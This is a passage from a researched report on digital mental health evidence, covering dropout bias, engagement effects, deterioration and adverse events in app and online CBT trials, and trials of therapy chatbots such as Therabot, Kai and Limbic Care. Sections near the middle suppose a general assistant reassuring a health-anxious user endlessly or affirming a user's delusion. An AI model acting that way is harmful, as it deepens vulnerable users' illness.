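The useless program appears to lower scores by 1.3 points. With a standard deviation of 5, that is an effect size of 0.27, almost the same as the pooled effect of apps on depression. But the dropout rates in this example differ more between the two groups than average. If 19 people left the program group and 13 left the waiting list, all of them still depressed, the false advantage would be about 0.4 points, or an effect size of 0.07.

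An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all 100 people in each group, so the researchers have to estimate the missing scores. One traditional method is to carry forward each person's last known score. If everyone started at 14, the program group's average becomes 10.5 and the waiting list's becomes 10.7, which leaves a false advantage of only 0.2 points. The method works here because the people who left hadn't improved, but it would miss the improvement in people who left because they felt better.

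*Digital therapeutics for mental health* says that mixed-effects models and other methods have increasingly replaced this method. A mixed-effects model uses the available scores to estimate how each person's symptoms change over time, and usually assumes that people with missing scores fared like similar people who answered. If the only recorded difference could be in starting scores, and everyone started at 14, the model can't distinguish the 30 missing people from those who stayed, and most of the false advantage remains. If weekly questionnaires had shown that these people weren't improving before they left, the model could correct for much of it. An intention-to-treat analysis therefore limits the bias but may not remove it.

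A substantial amount of data is often missing. In *Wish You Were Here* (Karin, Dear and colleagues, 2018), 138 of 820 people (17%) who took web-based psychotherapy for depression had no score after treatment. In *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy* (Karin, Crane and colleagues, 2021), 36% of 6,701 people who took internet CBT in routine care had no score after treatment.

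Dropout can also make a program look worse than it is. *Data Missing Not at Random in Mobile Health Research* notes that some people may lose interest in a study because their symptoms have already improved. If the 30 people missing from the program group had been among the 60 who improved, the program group would have averaged 12.0, and the program would have looked harmful. A result can be biased even when dropout rates are equal, because different kinds of people may leave each group. *Effectiveness of the mobile application Holidaily in reducing work-related rumination* cites a simulation study that found this, and also found that unequal dropout does not always cause bias.

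At average dropout rates, missing scores alone probably can't explain the pooled benefit of apps. But a single trial that lost 40% of its app group and 15% of its control group deserves little trust unless the researchers tested how the result changes under pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out.

### Apps released to the public

Use drops much faster outside trials. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) studied 93 unguided Android apps for anxiety, depression or emotional well-being, each with at least 10,000 installs. The usage data came from a panel of phone users, not from the developers. Retention figures were available for 59 apps. For the median app, 69.4% of new users opened it the next day, 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30.

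The 3.3% only includes people who opened the app on day 30 itself, so some of the other 97% may still have been using it. If everyone who was still using the app opened it once a week, on random days, about 23% of the original users would still be active. The true figure is probably between 3.3% and 23%. Retention on day 30 was 6.1% for mood trackers and diaries, 4.7% for meditation apps and zero for breathing exercise apps. Baumel and colleagues suggest that people may stop opening a breathing app once they have learned the exercise.

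Programs with a definite end make it easier to see how far people get. *Beyond the Trial* (Fleming, Bavin and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 articles on seven self-help programs and apps available to the public. Between 0.5% and 28.6% of users completed the program or kept using it for at least six weeks. MoodGYM, an online depression course, had 82,159 registrations over 16 months. Of those who registered, 37% completed at least one of the five modules, and only 10% completed two or more. PTSD Coach, an app for post-traumatic stress, did much better: 41.6% of users were still using it after a month, and 28.6% after three months.

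*Real-World Meditation App Engagement* (Adams, Davies and colleagues, 2026) studied 668 people who had just downloaded the meditation app Medito, and also found higher retention than Baumel and colleagues. About 28% used the app on day 7, 19% on day 14 and 16% on day 30. Participants had intended to meditate for a median of 300 minutes in the first month, but meditated for a median of 16. Even these figures may be too high for ordinary users, because the participants had agreed to join a study and fill in a long survey.

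People use digital programs more in trials than outside them, for several reasons. Volunteers who complete an enrolment interview and sign a consent form have made some commitment. Research staff contact them and ask how they are, and many trials pay them to complete questionnaires. Some participants may persist to please the researchers. Recruitment also selects people who like the idea of an online treatment. In the review by Elkes and colleagues, 74% of trials encouraged people to use the program, for example with automatic notifications, phone calls or feedback on exercises. Of the trials Liu and colleagues pooled, 78.5% included human contact, which was associated with lower attrition.

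Paying participants mainly helps get the questionnaires completed. A voucher for the final survey gives people a reason to answer it but no extra reason to do the lessons, so a trial can have excellent follow-up and poor adherence.

Low uptake is another problem. In Liu and colleagues' study, 92% of people who had already agreed to try an app did so, but ConsultantLive reports that uptake in ordinary settings has been as low as 2% in some countries. At that rate, a health service that offers an app to 1,000 patients would get 20 users. If the app produced nine extra recoveries per 100 users, that would be about two in total.

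### Whether more use brings more benefit

The evidence that benefit rises in proportion to use is weaker than researchers and app developers often assume. If benefit did rise this way, a program that people abandon after a week would help them much less than its trial suggests.

*Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes* (Gan, McGillivray and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 studies, mostly of online programs. In 14, greater use of the program was associated with greater improvement. Five had mixed results, and 16 found no significant association. The pooled correlation between modules completed and improvement was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

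The relationship is weaker for apps. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) found a pooled correlation of 0.16 across 13 studies. Seven more studies had reported a non-significant association without giving the numbers, and counting their correlations as zero lowered the pooled figure to 0.11. Individual studies often test several measures of use, and most of the results are not significant. Of 42 associations between app use and depression, nine were significant, all in the expected direction.

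A correlation of 0.16 is small. If use and improvement both follow a bell curve, about 55% of people who use the app more than the median will improve more than the median, compared with 45% of people who use it less. With a correlation of 0.25, the figures are 58% and 42%.

Even this small difference may not be due to the app. People who feel better may keep using an app because it seems to work, so the improvement could cause the use. People who are less ill may also find it easier to do the exercises and to recover. In the remote depression trial, people whose PHQ-9 scores were one standard deviation higher at the start used their app 21% less. *Posttraumatic Symptoms as Predictors of Engagement With a Mobile App* describes similar findings in some other studies but not all. Support can also explain a link between use and improvement. In one study in the review by Gan and colleagues, people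 who spent more time on a depression program had lower symptoms afterwards, but the association disappeared once the analysis accounted for email support.

On the other hand, some people stop early because they have recovered, which would hide a real benefit of use. Crude measures of use could also hide it. Someone who logs in ten times to look at a mood chart has the same login count as someone who logs in ten times and works through an exercise each time. The correlation was 0.19 for completed activities and 0.12 for the number of sessions, but the intervals overlap, so it isn't clear that activities matter more.

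Another approach is to estimate the benefit among people who used the program properly. The usual method, per-protocol analysis, counts only those people, so it has the same bias as counting only finishers. In 17 trials that Elkes and colleagues pooled, it raised the effect size only from 0.14 to 0.18.

A complier analysis avoids this problem by keeping all participants in the analysis. If the program group does 1.2 points better on average than the control group, and 40% of its members used the program enough, the benefit to those people is 1.2 / 0.4 = 3 points, provided that the other 60% gained nothing. Only two of the 184 trials used this method. Their pooled effect rose from 0.16 to 0.19 with it, and both intervals included zero.

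People probably benefit a little from using a program more, at least when the extra use consists of exercises. To find out how much, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, as Linardon and colleagues recommend. Until then, the small benefit in trials isn't a reason to expect heavier users to do much better, or to assume that someone who quits after three lessons has gained nothing.

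### Why general assistants may differ

Many app users drop out when they have to download an app or enrol in a course, a stage that people who use a general assistant for emotional support have usually passed. Someone who has ChatGPT on his phone for work, for example, can start right away. He may also open it every day for months without mentioning his mood, so any comparison with a depression app's retention should count only conversations about distress, not all daily use.

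Those conversations probably come in bursts. *Did Usage of Mental Health Apps Change during COVID-19?* suggests that people may use mental health apps only when they need them, with long breaks in between. This pattern seems even more likely with an assistant, because people keep it on their phones for other reasons. Someone who asks for help with a panic attack in March and again in June would count as a dropout from an eight-week course, even though they may have got what they wanted both times. But they may never practise anything between the attacks, and practice is a large part of CBT.

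Overuse is a greater risk with an assistant than with a course, because a course runs out of lessons while an assistant will answer the same worry every night for a year. A person with health anxiety might ask it forty times whether a headache is a tumour and feel calmer for ten minutes each time, without learning to tolerate the doubt. The correlations from program and app trials can't be extended to someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night, since those trials mostly compare people who did few exercises with people who did more.

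In app trials, people who improve may keep using the app because they like the results, which makes heavy use look beneficial. General assistants could show the opposite pattern. If people turn to an assistant when they feel bad, heavy users will be more distressed than light users even if the assistant does them no harm. So a survey that finds more depression among heavy users can't show by itself that the assistant caused it.

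## Deterioration and adverse events in program and app trials

Some people finish an online program more depressed than when they started, and researchers can't tell how many from an average effect of 0.3. To count them, researchers need a threshold that separates real worsening from measurement error.

### How much worse counts as deterioration

Most analyses use the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax published in 1991. A change counts only if it exceeds this threshold:

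Threshold = 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability measures how closely two scores agree when the same people, without having changed, fill in a questionnaire twice. It ranges from 0 to 1. Multiplying the standard deviation (SD) by √(1 − reliability) gives the typical error in a single score. A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, which is why the formula includes √2. The 1.96 sets the threshold so that error alone would carry only 5% of unchanged people past it, half of them upwards and half downwards. For the PHQ-9, with an SD of 5 and a reliability of 0.85, the threshold is:

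1.96 × 5 × 1.41 × 0.39 = 5.4 points

PHQ-9 totals are whole numbers, so a score has to rise by at least 6 points to count as deterioration. A rise from 12 to 17 doesn't count, even though it takes a person from moderate to moderately severe depression. Anyone who starts at 22 or higher can't be counted as deteriorated, because the scale stops at 27. But even if nobody in a trial really changed, about 2.5% would appear to have deteriorated. The difference in rates between the program and control groups is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

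### Rates in program trials

Deterioration is rare enough that a single trial can seldom show whether a program or app affects it. In *Efficacy of a mobile-based approach-avoidance task training (PROTECTapp)*, a trial with young adults who had trouble controlling their internet use, 4 people deteriorated in the app group and 2 on the waiting list, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the deterioration rate from 9% to 6%.

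Researchers have therefore pooled individual records, as they did for average improvement. *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?* (Ebert, Donkin and colleagues, 2016) covers guided programs. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren, Riper and colleagues, 2018) covers unguided programs, using the 13 trials from the 2017 analysis of average benefits. Alexander Rozental, a psychologist at Stockholm University, and his colleagues studied internet CBT more generally. According to MDedge's *Who's best suited for Internet-based CBT?* (2017), 61% of their patients sought help for anxiety disorders and 20% for depression, and treatment typically included brief, regular contact with a therapist.

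| Treatment | Trials | People | Deteriorated in program groups | Deteriorated in control groups | Program v control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided programs for depression | 18 | 2,079 | 3.4% | 7.6% | Relative risk 0.47 (0.29 to 0.75) |
| Unguided programs for depression | 13 | 3,805 | 5.8% | 9.1% | Odds ratio 0.62 (0.46 to 0.83) |
| Internet CBT for various conditions | 29 | 2,866 | 5.8% | 17.4% | Odds ratio 0.32 (0.23 to 0.45) |

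In all three analyses, people were less likely to deteriorate with a program than without one. For unguided programs, the closest comparison to a general assistant, about 3 fewer people per 100 deteriorated. Karyotaki and colleagues also counted any rise of one point or more as deterioration, and by that measure 26.2% of people in unguided programs got worse, compared with 35.3% of controls.

In Rozental's control groups, 17.4% of people deteriorated, about twice the control rate in the other two analyses. These controls were on waiting lists, which may make people worse. But waiting lists can't fully explain the difference, because most controls in the guided trials were also on them, and only 7.6% of the controls in those trials deteriorated. The difference may have more to do with the conditions treated and the scales used. For someone with depression, the other analyses' control rates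 of 8% to 9% are probably a better guide to how often people deteriorate without a program.

It also isn't clear that a guide prevents deterioration. The rate was lower in guided programs than in unguided ones, but it was also lower in the control groups of the guided trials, so the two sets of trials may have recruited different people.

The newest analysis of this kind, *Modifiers of effectiveness and deterioration, and prognostic factors of adherence* (Ciharova, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It pooled records from nine trials, covering 1,094 women with depression during pregnancy or in the year after birth. The programs reduced symptoms by about as much as in other adults (an effect of 0.29), but the odds ratio for deterioration was 0.80, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.32. That interval is compatible with both the earlier results and no protection against deterioration.

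The protection against deterioration may not last. In four comparisons of guided programs with follow-up at six to ten months, 6.0% of participants in the programs and 5.3% of controls had deteriorated. With only 594 participants, the interval was too wide to show whether the programs still helped, made no difference or did harm.

### Who deteriorates

A low average rate of deterioration is less reassuring if the harm falls mainly on one group. In the guided trials, education was the only characteristic that changed the programs' effect on deterioration. Among people with no more than a high school education, 10.2% deteriorated in the programs and 6.3% in the control groups. Among people with more education, the rates were 3.7% and 8.1%.

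This finding is weak by itself. The increase among less educated people was not statistically significant, and Ebert and colleagues tested 12 characteristics of the participants, trials and programs. If none of these characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. Less educated people were also about as likely as others to benefit. For each extra person among them who deteriorated, about nine more responded to treatment.

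Rozental's analysis gives the finding some support. Among people who received internet CBT, those with a university degree had about half the odds of deteriorating, and people who were older or in a relationship also had lower odds. None of these characteristics was linked to deterioration in the control groups. Rozental noted that the treatment requires people to read a lot and do much of the work alone. An assistant could explain the same material in simpler words, which might help, although a confused user would still have to realise they need to ask.

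Karyotaki and colleagues found no link between deterioration and education, age, sex, employment, relationship status, anxiety, severity or how much of the program people completed. But 90% of their participants had at least finished high school, so the analysis was a poor test of whether unguided programs harm people with little education.

In Rozental's data, people with more severe symptoms at the start were less likely to deteriorate, whether or not they got treatment. This may come from the measurement, since people with high scores have less room to get worse, and people who join a trial at a bad time tend to move back towards their usual level. The finding doesn't show that unguided help is safer for very ill people.

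### Deterioration in app trials

Less is known about apps. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported on adverse events. Trials that enrolled people with schizophrenia or tested apps that monitor symptoms were more likely to do so.

The pooled deterioration rate, which could be calculated from only 13 app groups, was 6.7% (interval 4.3% to 10.1%). The odds ratio against controls was 0.79 (0.62 to 1.01), so if 6.7% of app users deteriorate, about 8.3% of similar people would do so without the app. This interval just includes 1, so equal rates remain possible, but the data don't suggest that apps increase deterioration on average.

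This estimate depends heavily on which trials reported deterioration. Researchers who count it may be more careful than others, which could make their rates more accurate, or they may have been more willing to publish the count when it favoured the app. Neither possibility is easy to check because most trials are missing from the estimate.

### What trials record as an adverse event

Trials differ in what they count as an adverse event. Under the international guidelines for clinical trials, an event is serious if it leads to outcomes such as death, a hospital stay or disability. *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* adds harms more specific to mental health treatment, including new symptoms and a lack of response.

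*Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) compared the plans and published results of 23 trials. Seven trials did not mention adverse events in any document, and one mentioned them only in its plan. Two stated that the question did not apply, seven reported that no events had occurred, and six reported at least one. Only a few assessed whether an event was serious or related to the program.

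These trials were probably better than most, because the review included only those that had registered in advance and published a full plan. Definitions of adverse events still varied widely. Some researchers used a symptom checklist, while others started from fatal or life-threatening events. Trials that offered human support were more likely to mention adverse events than trials with remote or no support (9 of 11 versus 6 of 12), but they did not report more of them.

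The number of adverse events a trial records depends partly on how actively researchers look for them. Gómez Bergin and colleagues describe a trial of EMPOWER, a smartphone system to prevent relapse in schizophrenia, in which support workers phoned participants every two weeks. The researchers recorded 13 adverse events related to the app, one of them serious. A trial that relied on a final online survey might have missed most of these and made the app look safer.

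More adverse events don't always mean a worse treatment, though. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a trial of BDD-NET, an online treatment for people preoccupied with flaws in their appearance. Early in the trial, 32% of the treatment group reported mild problems such as increased anxiety, compared with 13% of people who got supportive therapy. These problems had gone by three months for all but four people in the treatment group. Two of the four said the exposure exercises, in which people deliberately face what they fear, caused anxiety that disturbed their sleep. Exposure is meant to provoke some anxiety, so a program that never upset anyone might not be treating the problem.

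### Harm from monitoring mood

Many apps ask users to rate their mood every day, and researchers often do the same to measure results. A daily question about sadness can remind people that they are ill.

*Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 studies of people with depression or bipolar disorder who rated their symptoms at least weekly for three months or more. Only 15 studies reported adverse events. The pooled rate of adverse events was about 4%, and about 2% of people said their mood had got worse. The mood figure came from four studies without random assignment, and people with these illnesses often get worse anyway, so it can't show that monitoring was the cause.

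Three randomised trials compared monitoring with no monitoring. The odds of finding the study burdensome or stressful were 3.4 times as high with monitoring, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 18.8. The review probably missed some harms, because the studies that reported adverse events did so by counting dropouts. Someone who felt worse but kept filling in the ratings would not have been counted.

The harms that people describe are plausible. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* lists several, including worry about choosing the wrong answer, guilt about missed entries and greater awareness of symptoms. A small risk of this kind may be worth accepting if someone reads the scores and acts on them, but it is harder to justify if nobody does.

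### Why a lower rate does not rule out harm

A program may harm some users even if it lowers the overall deterioration rate. Suppose that 9 out of 100 people would deteriorate without a program, and that the program prevents 5 of those cases but makes 2 other people worse, so 6 people deteriorate. A trial would show a fall from 9% to 6%, which is close to the real result for unguided programs, but researchers could not identify the 2 people the program harmed.

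In unguided programs, 5.8% of people deteriorated, compared with 9.1% in control groups. From these rates alone, the share of people whom the programs caused to deteriorate could be anywhere from zero to 5.8%. It would be zero if everyone who got worse in a program would have got worse anyway, and 5.8% if none of them would have. In the second case, the programs would also have prevented deterioration in all of the 9.1% who would otherwise have got worse. The true share is probably much nearer to zero, because many people with depression get worse for reasons unrelated to a program.

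If being on a waiting list makes some people worse, a program can have a lower deterioration rate than the waiting list without protecting anyone. In the four comparisons of guided programs with some other support, such as an online discussion group, 3.5% of people deteriorated with the program and 5.5% with the other support. The relative risk was 0.60, but the interval ran from 0.20 to 1.76, so the program could have been better or worse than the other support.

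### Harm among people who leave a study

People who feel worse may stop answering questionnaires, and then the trial does not record their deterioration. Because dropout is often higher in program groups, this could make programs look safer than they are.

In a small trial, the deterioration rate can depend heavily on how researchers count people with missing scores. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a trial in which nobody who completed the final questionnaire had deteriorated. When the researchers counted everyone with missing scores as deteriorated, the rate was 11% (four people) in the program group and still zero in the control group. Surely not all four had deteriorated, but some of them may have.

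*Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports a larger trial, with 1,045 people. At follow-up, 9.0% of the app group and 10.1% of the controls had deteriorated on the PHQ-9. The rates were also similar for anxiety (16.1% and 15.0% on the GAD-7) and for suicidal thoughts (22.7% and 24.4%). But the researchers had these data for only 40% of the app group and 59% of the controls. If 15% of the missing app users and 10.1% of the missing controls had deteriorated on the PHQ-9, the app group's overall rate would have been 12.6%, compared with 10.1% for the controls.

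The pooled result for unguided programs is more robust. Among people who answered the final questionnaire, 6.1% deteriorated in the program groups and 9.1% in the control groups. About 28% of the program groups and 22% of the controls had dropped out. If the controls who dropped out deteriorated as often as those who stayed, the programs' advantage would disappear if about 17% of the people who dropped out of them had deteriorated, almost three times the rate among those who stayed in the programs. That is possible, but it would require a strong link between getting worse and dropping out.

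Asking people why they dropped out would help researchers identify adverse events. Gómez Bergin and colleagues found trials that had reported no adverse events even though some participants' reasons for dropping out would have met the definition of one, sometimes a serious one.

### When a trial reports no adverse events

Many trials report no adverse events. *Mind-body internet and mobile-based interventions for depression and anxiety in adults* is a review of programs for people with chronic physical illness. Eighteen of its trials reported on adverse events, and nine of those had none. In trials that found any, they affected between 2% and 11% of people.

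A result of zero doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n people has an event is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no events is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no event occurs among n people, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/n, or 3% for 100 people. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Only people the researchers actually observed count toward n. If they assigned 200 people to an app and followed up only 120, the limit is 3/120, or 2.5%, not 1.5%.

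The 92 app trials behind the pooled effect of 0.43 had about 180 participants each, or roughly 90 per app group if the groups were equal. If none of those 90 people has an adverse event, the trial can only rule out rates above about 3.3%. If an app caused a suicide attempt in 1 out of every 1,000 users, there would be a 91% chance of no such attempts among 90 users, but about 1,000 extra attempts among a million users. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people with no events.

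The rule also works only if researchers would notice any event and later users resemble the participants. Neither is safe to assume for general assistants, since many trials excluded people at high risk of suicide.

### Harms that symptom scales miss

A person can be worse off after using a program even if their symptom score doesn't rise. For *Treatment Without Cost?*, Baumeister, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025) asked people about side effects after a 12-week unguided program for depression. The program reduced depressive symptoms compared with a waiting list, but 22% of those who answered reported at least one side effect. The most common was a fear that they had done the exercises wrongly and got worse as a result (15%). Almost half said the program took too much time or put them under pressure to perform, and 42% said it did not address their personal problems well enough.

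These figures are hard to compare with the deterioration rates, because a complaint about time pressure is much less serious than a six-point rise on the PHQ-9. The researchers did not ask the controls, and only about 100 of the 153 people in the program group answered. Of those who answered, 2% felt that the program had changed them for the worse.

Deterioration rates don't measure delayed care, a potentially serious harm. About 60% of people with moderately severe depression in unguided programs did not respond. A man whose PHQ-9 score stays at 16 for nine weeks has not deteriorated, but if he would otherwise have seen a doctor in the second week, he has lost seven weeks of treatment. Trials against usual care can detect some of this harm because their controls are free to seek treatment. Waiting-list trials detect less of it because their controls may be putting off treatment too.

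A program can also make people more willing to see a therapist in person. Of the 63 people who answered a question about this from Baumeister and colleagues, 38 said the program had done so. But they had joined the study through clinics, so they may have been more open to therapy than someone who tells only ChatGPT about their depression.

Dependence rarely comes up in these trials. One exception is *USleep*, a trial of audio apps for sleep, in which 12 people (3.6% of those who downloaded the app) reported negative effects, including relying on the app to fall asleep when they didn't need it. Most courses in these trials end after a couple of months, so dependence has less time to develop than it does with open-ended use of an assistant.

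Symptom scales are even less suited to detecting delusions. The PHQ-9 has no question about unusual beliefs, and someone who becomes convinced that he has a special mission may feel hopeful and energetic, so his score could fall as he becomes more ill. Baumeister and colleagues were unlikely to see such cases because they excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. Lessons written in advance also can't change in response to a user's delusion, so they can't affirm it as a conversation might. Trials of fixed programs therefore provide almost no evidence about how often an assistant might reinforce a delusion.

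## Randomised trials of chatbots built for mental health

Researchers test chatbots built for mental health in much the same way as online courses, with screened volunteers, symptom scales and a comparison group. But the newest of these chatbots hold open-ended conversations, as ChatGPT does, so their trials can show whether conversation adds to the benefit of fixed lessons and whether it causes harms that lessons don't.

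### Scripted and generative chatbots

A scripted chatbot sends only messages that someone wrote in advance. Suppose a user types that she ruined a presentation at work and is useless. The software looks for keywords, or asks her to pick from a few buttons, and sends the reply its designers prepared for self-criticism, such as an exercise on all-or-nothing thinking.

Woebot was an early chatbot that delivered CBT. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks of Woebot or to an e-book about depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports an effect size of about 0.44 in Woebot's favour for depression and no significant difference in anxiety.

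Some chatbots use machine learning to work out what the user means but choose their replies from a prewritten set. Researchers call these retrieval-based, and many reviews count them as AI chatbots. A generative chatbot composes its replies with a language model. If a user says a presentation went badly, it could ask what went wrong and build an exercise around her answer. *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment* likens exchanges with generative chatbots to unstructured clinical conversations.

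Clinicians can read every message a scripted chatbot might send before anyone uses it, which isn't possible with a generative chatbot. Some products mix the two approaches. Limbic Care, for example, uses a language model for conversation and separate clinical software to identify the user's problem and recommend an exercise.

Even a generative therapy chatbot has advantages over a general assistant, because its developers build it around recognised techniques and trials usually have staff who respond to emergencies. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that the team behind the chatbot Therabot made a similar point about companion chatbots, which can be very engaging although nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat clinical-level symptoms. The results of therapy chatbot trials are therefore closer to a best case for ChatGPT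 than to a forecast of how it would perform.

### Four recent trials

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Length | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | 8 weeks | Better | Better |
| Kai | 995 students in distress | Group therapy; waiting list | 12 weeks, plus 3 months' follow-up | Better than waiting list, similar to group therapy | Better than both |
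| Limbic Care | 540 adults with symptoms | Workbooks with the same content | 6 weeks | No difference | No difference |
| Maternal health chatbot | 400 pregnant women and new mothers | Children's books | 12 months | No difference | No difference |

The two trials that used a waiting list found a benefit, while the two that gave the control group something else did not. The comparison group is a plausible reason, since unguided programs look almost three times as effective when compared with a waiting list as with usual care, but the trials also differ in many other ways. Another trial in students tested Flourish, an AI app that aims to improve well-being rather than treat a disorder, so its results are less relevant to people with depression.

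### Therabot and Kai

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) compared Therabot with a waiting list in participants recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The Therabot group got daily prompts to use the chatbot for the first four weeks and could use it without prompts for the next four. Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group, at both four and eight weeks.

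Of the people given Therabot, 95% used it. On average they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with it. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson, one of the researchers, equates this with about eight therapy sessions and calls the results comparable to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so it did not test that comparison.

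The trial was also small, given that it covered three conditions. Small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because a modest effect would not have reached significance. Heinz and colleagues recommend that future trials use an active control and compare Therabot with a similar amount of in-person therapy.

The Kai trial had almost five times as many participants. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 336 students to Kai, 331 to face-to-face group therapy and 328 to a waiting list. The trial ran from April to October 2025. After 12 weeks, students who used Kai scored 2.15 points lower on the GAD-7 than the waiting list (interval 1.65 to 2.65) and 1.99 points lower on the PHQ-9 (1.35 to 2.63), according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).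 With a standard deviation of 5, both effects are about 0.4 standard deviations, slightly below the 0.5 for unguided internet CBT against a waiting list.

Kai also outperformed group therapy on anxiety, by 2.17 points. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the two differences together show how group therapy compared with the waiting list:

2.15 − 2.17 = −0.02 points

Group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety by week 12, so the trial can't show that Kai is better than a therapy that works for anxiety. Students in group therapy did report somewhat better well-being than those on the waiting list, and their depression scores did not differ significantly from those of Kai users.

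HCPLive, a medical news site, reports that among students who started with clinical anxiety, 57.9% fell below the clinical level with Kai, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. On a bell curve, going from 9.8% to 57.9% takes a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations, while the average difference of two points on the GAD-7 is roughly half a standard deviation. Perhaps students with clinical anxiety benefited far more than the rest, or the remission analysis counted people differently. The average difference is the safer guide until another trial repeats the result.

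Three months after treatment, Kai users still scored 2.08 points lower on anxiety and 1.79 points lower on depression than students on the waiting list. Many online programs lose more of their advantage than Kai did. However, about 35% of each group had dropped out by then, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, and the students rated their own symptoms. Kai had no significant effect on post-traumatic stress at the end of treatment or three months later.

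Students used Kai on three days a week on average, for a total of 83 minutes, and 61% were still active in week 12. Those who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot used it more, and those who used it more improved more. ReachMD reports a statistical model in which a stronger bond leads to more use, and more use leads to improvement. But, as with other apps, the improvement could equally have come first.

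Another reason for caution is that Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes Kai. Kai is also not fully automated. According to a press release on EurekAlert!, it alerts a human support team, available around the clock, when it detects acute distress, so even the 0.4 may not carry over to a general assistant.

### Limbic Care and the maternal health chatbot

The Limbic Care trial is the most useful of the four for judging what conversation adds. The control group got the same CBT lessons and exercises as the app group, but as a PDF workbook. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from how the app delivered the material, including its use of a chatbot.

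The researchers, who had also developed the app, used Prolific to recruit US adults who had at least mild symptoms and were not in therapy. They excluded anyone who reported being at risk of harming themselves or others. They paid participants to answer weekly questionnaires, but not to use the app or the workbook.

| Over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
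| Fall in PHQ-9 score | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Fall in GAD-7 score | 2.7 | 3.5 |

People using the app spent almost four times as long on it as others spent on the workbook, but their symptoms improved no more. Anxiety fell further in the workbook group, but that group started out more anxious, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this.

The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether the app or the workbook helped, or that the app works as well as a standard treatment. Much of the improvement in both groups was probably natural recovery. The workbook group looked at their workbooks for only 16 minutes in six weeks, and it's hard to believe that so little reading lowered PHQ-9 scores by almost 3 points.

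The researchers put more weight on "guided sessions", in which the chatbot asks about a problem and recommends suitable exercises. About 30% of app users completed at least one, and those who did more of them had larger improvements in anxiety, though they may simply have been more motivated. The researchers also compared them with people who had made reasonable use of the workbook, and found a significant difference in how well people functioned in daily life but not in depression or anxiety. This exploratory finding on one of four scales is a reason to run another trial that randomly assigns people to the sessions.

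People also used the app less as the weeks passed, spending 21 minutes with it in the first week and 5 minutes in the sixth. Conversation seems to slow, but not stop, the decline in use seen in other digital programs.

The maternal health trial lasted much longer. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in JAMA Network Open. Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers enrolled 400 people from racial or ethnic minorities across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a generative chatbot for a year, and the other half got a children's book every month.

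After 12 months, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7 (interval from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher) and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 (1.05 lower to 0.59 higher). Both intervals are fairly narrow, and the PHQ-9 interval excludes the pooled effect of apps on depression, which would be a fall of 1.4 points assuming a standard deviation of 5. Shroff (2026) also reports the null result in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*.

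However, the chatbot wasn't really a therapist. The trial's design matches that of the Rosie trial, and FindATrial's *A chatbot providing health information for mothers* describes Rosie as an educational tool that answers health questions. In an earlier pilot, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, the questions covered pregnancy, parenting and child development. There is little reason to expect answers to such questions to relieve depression.

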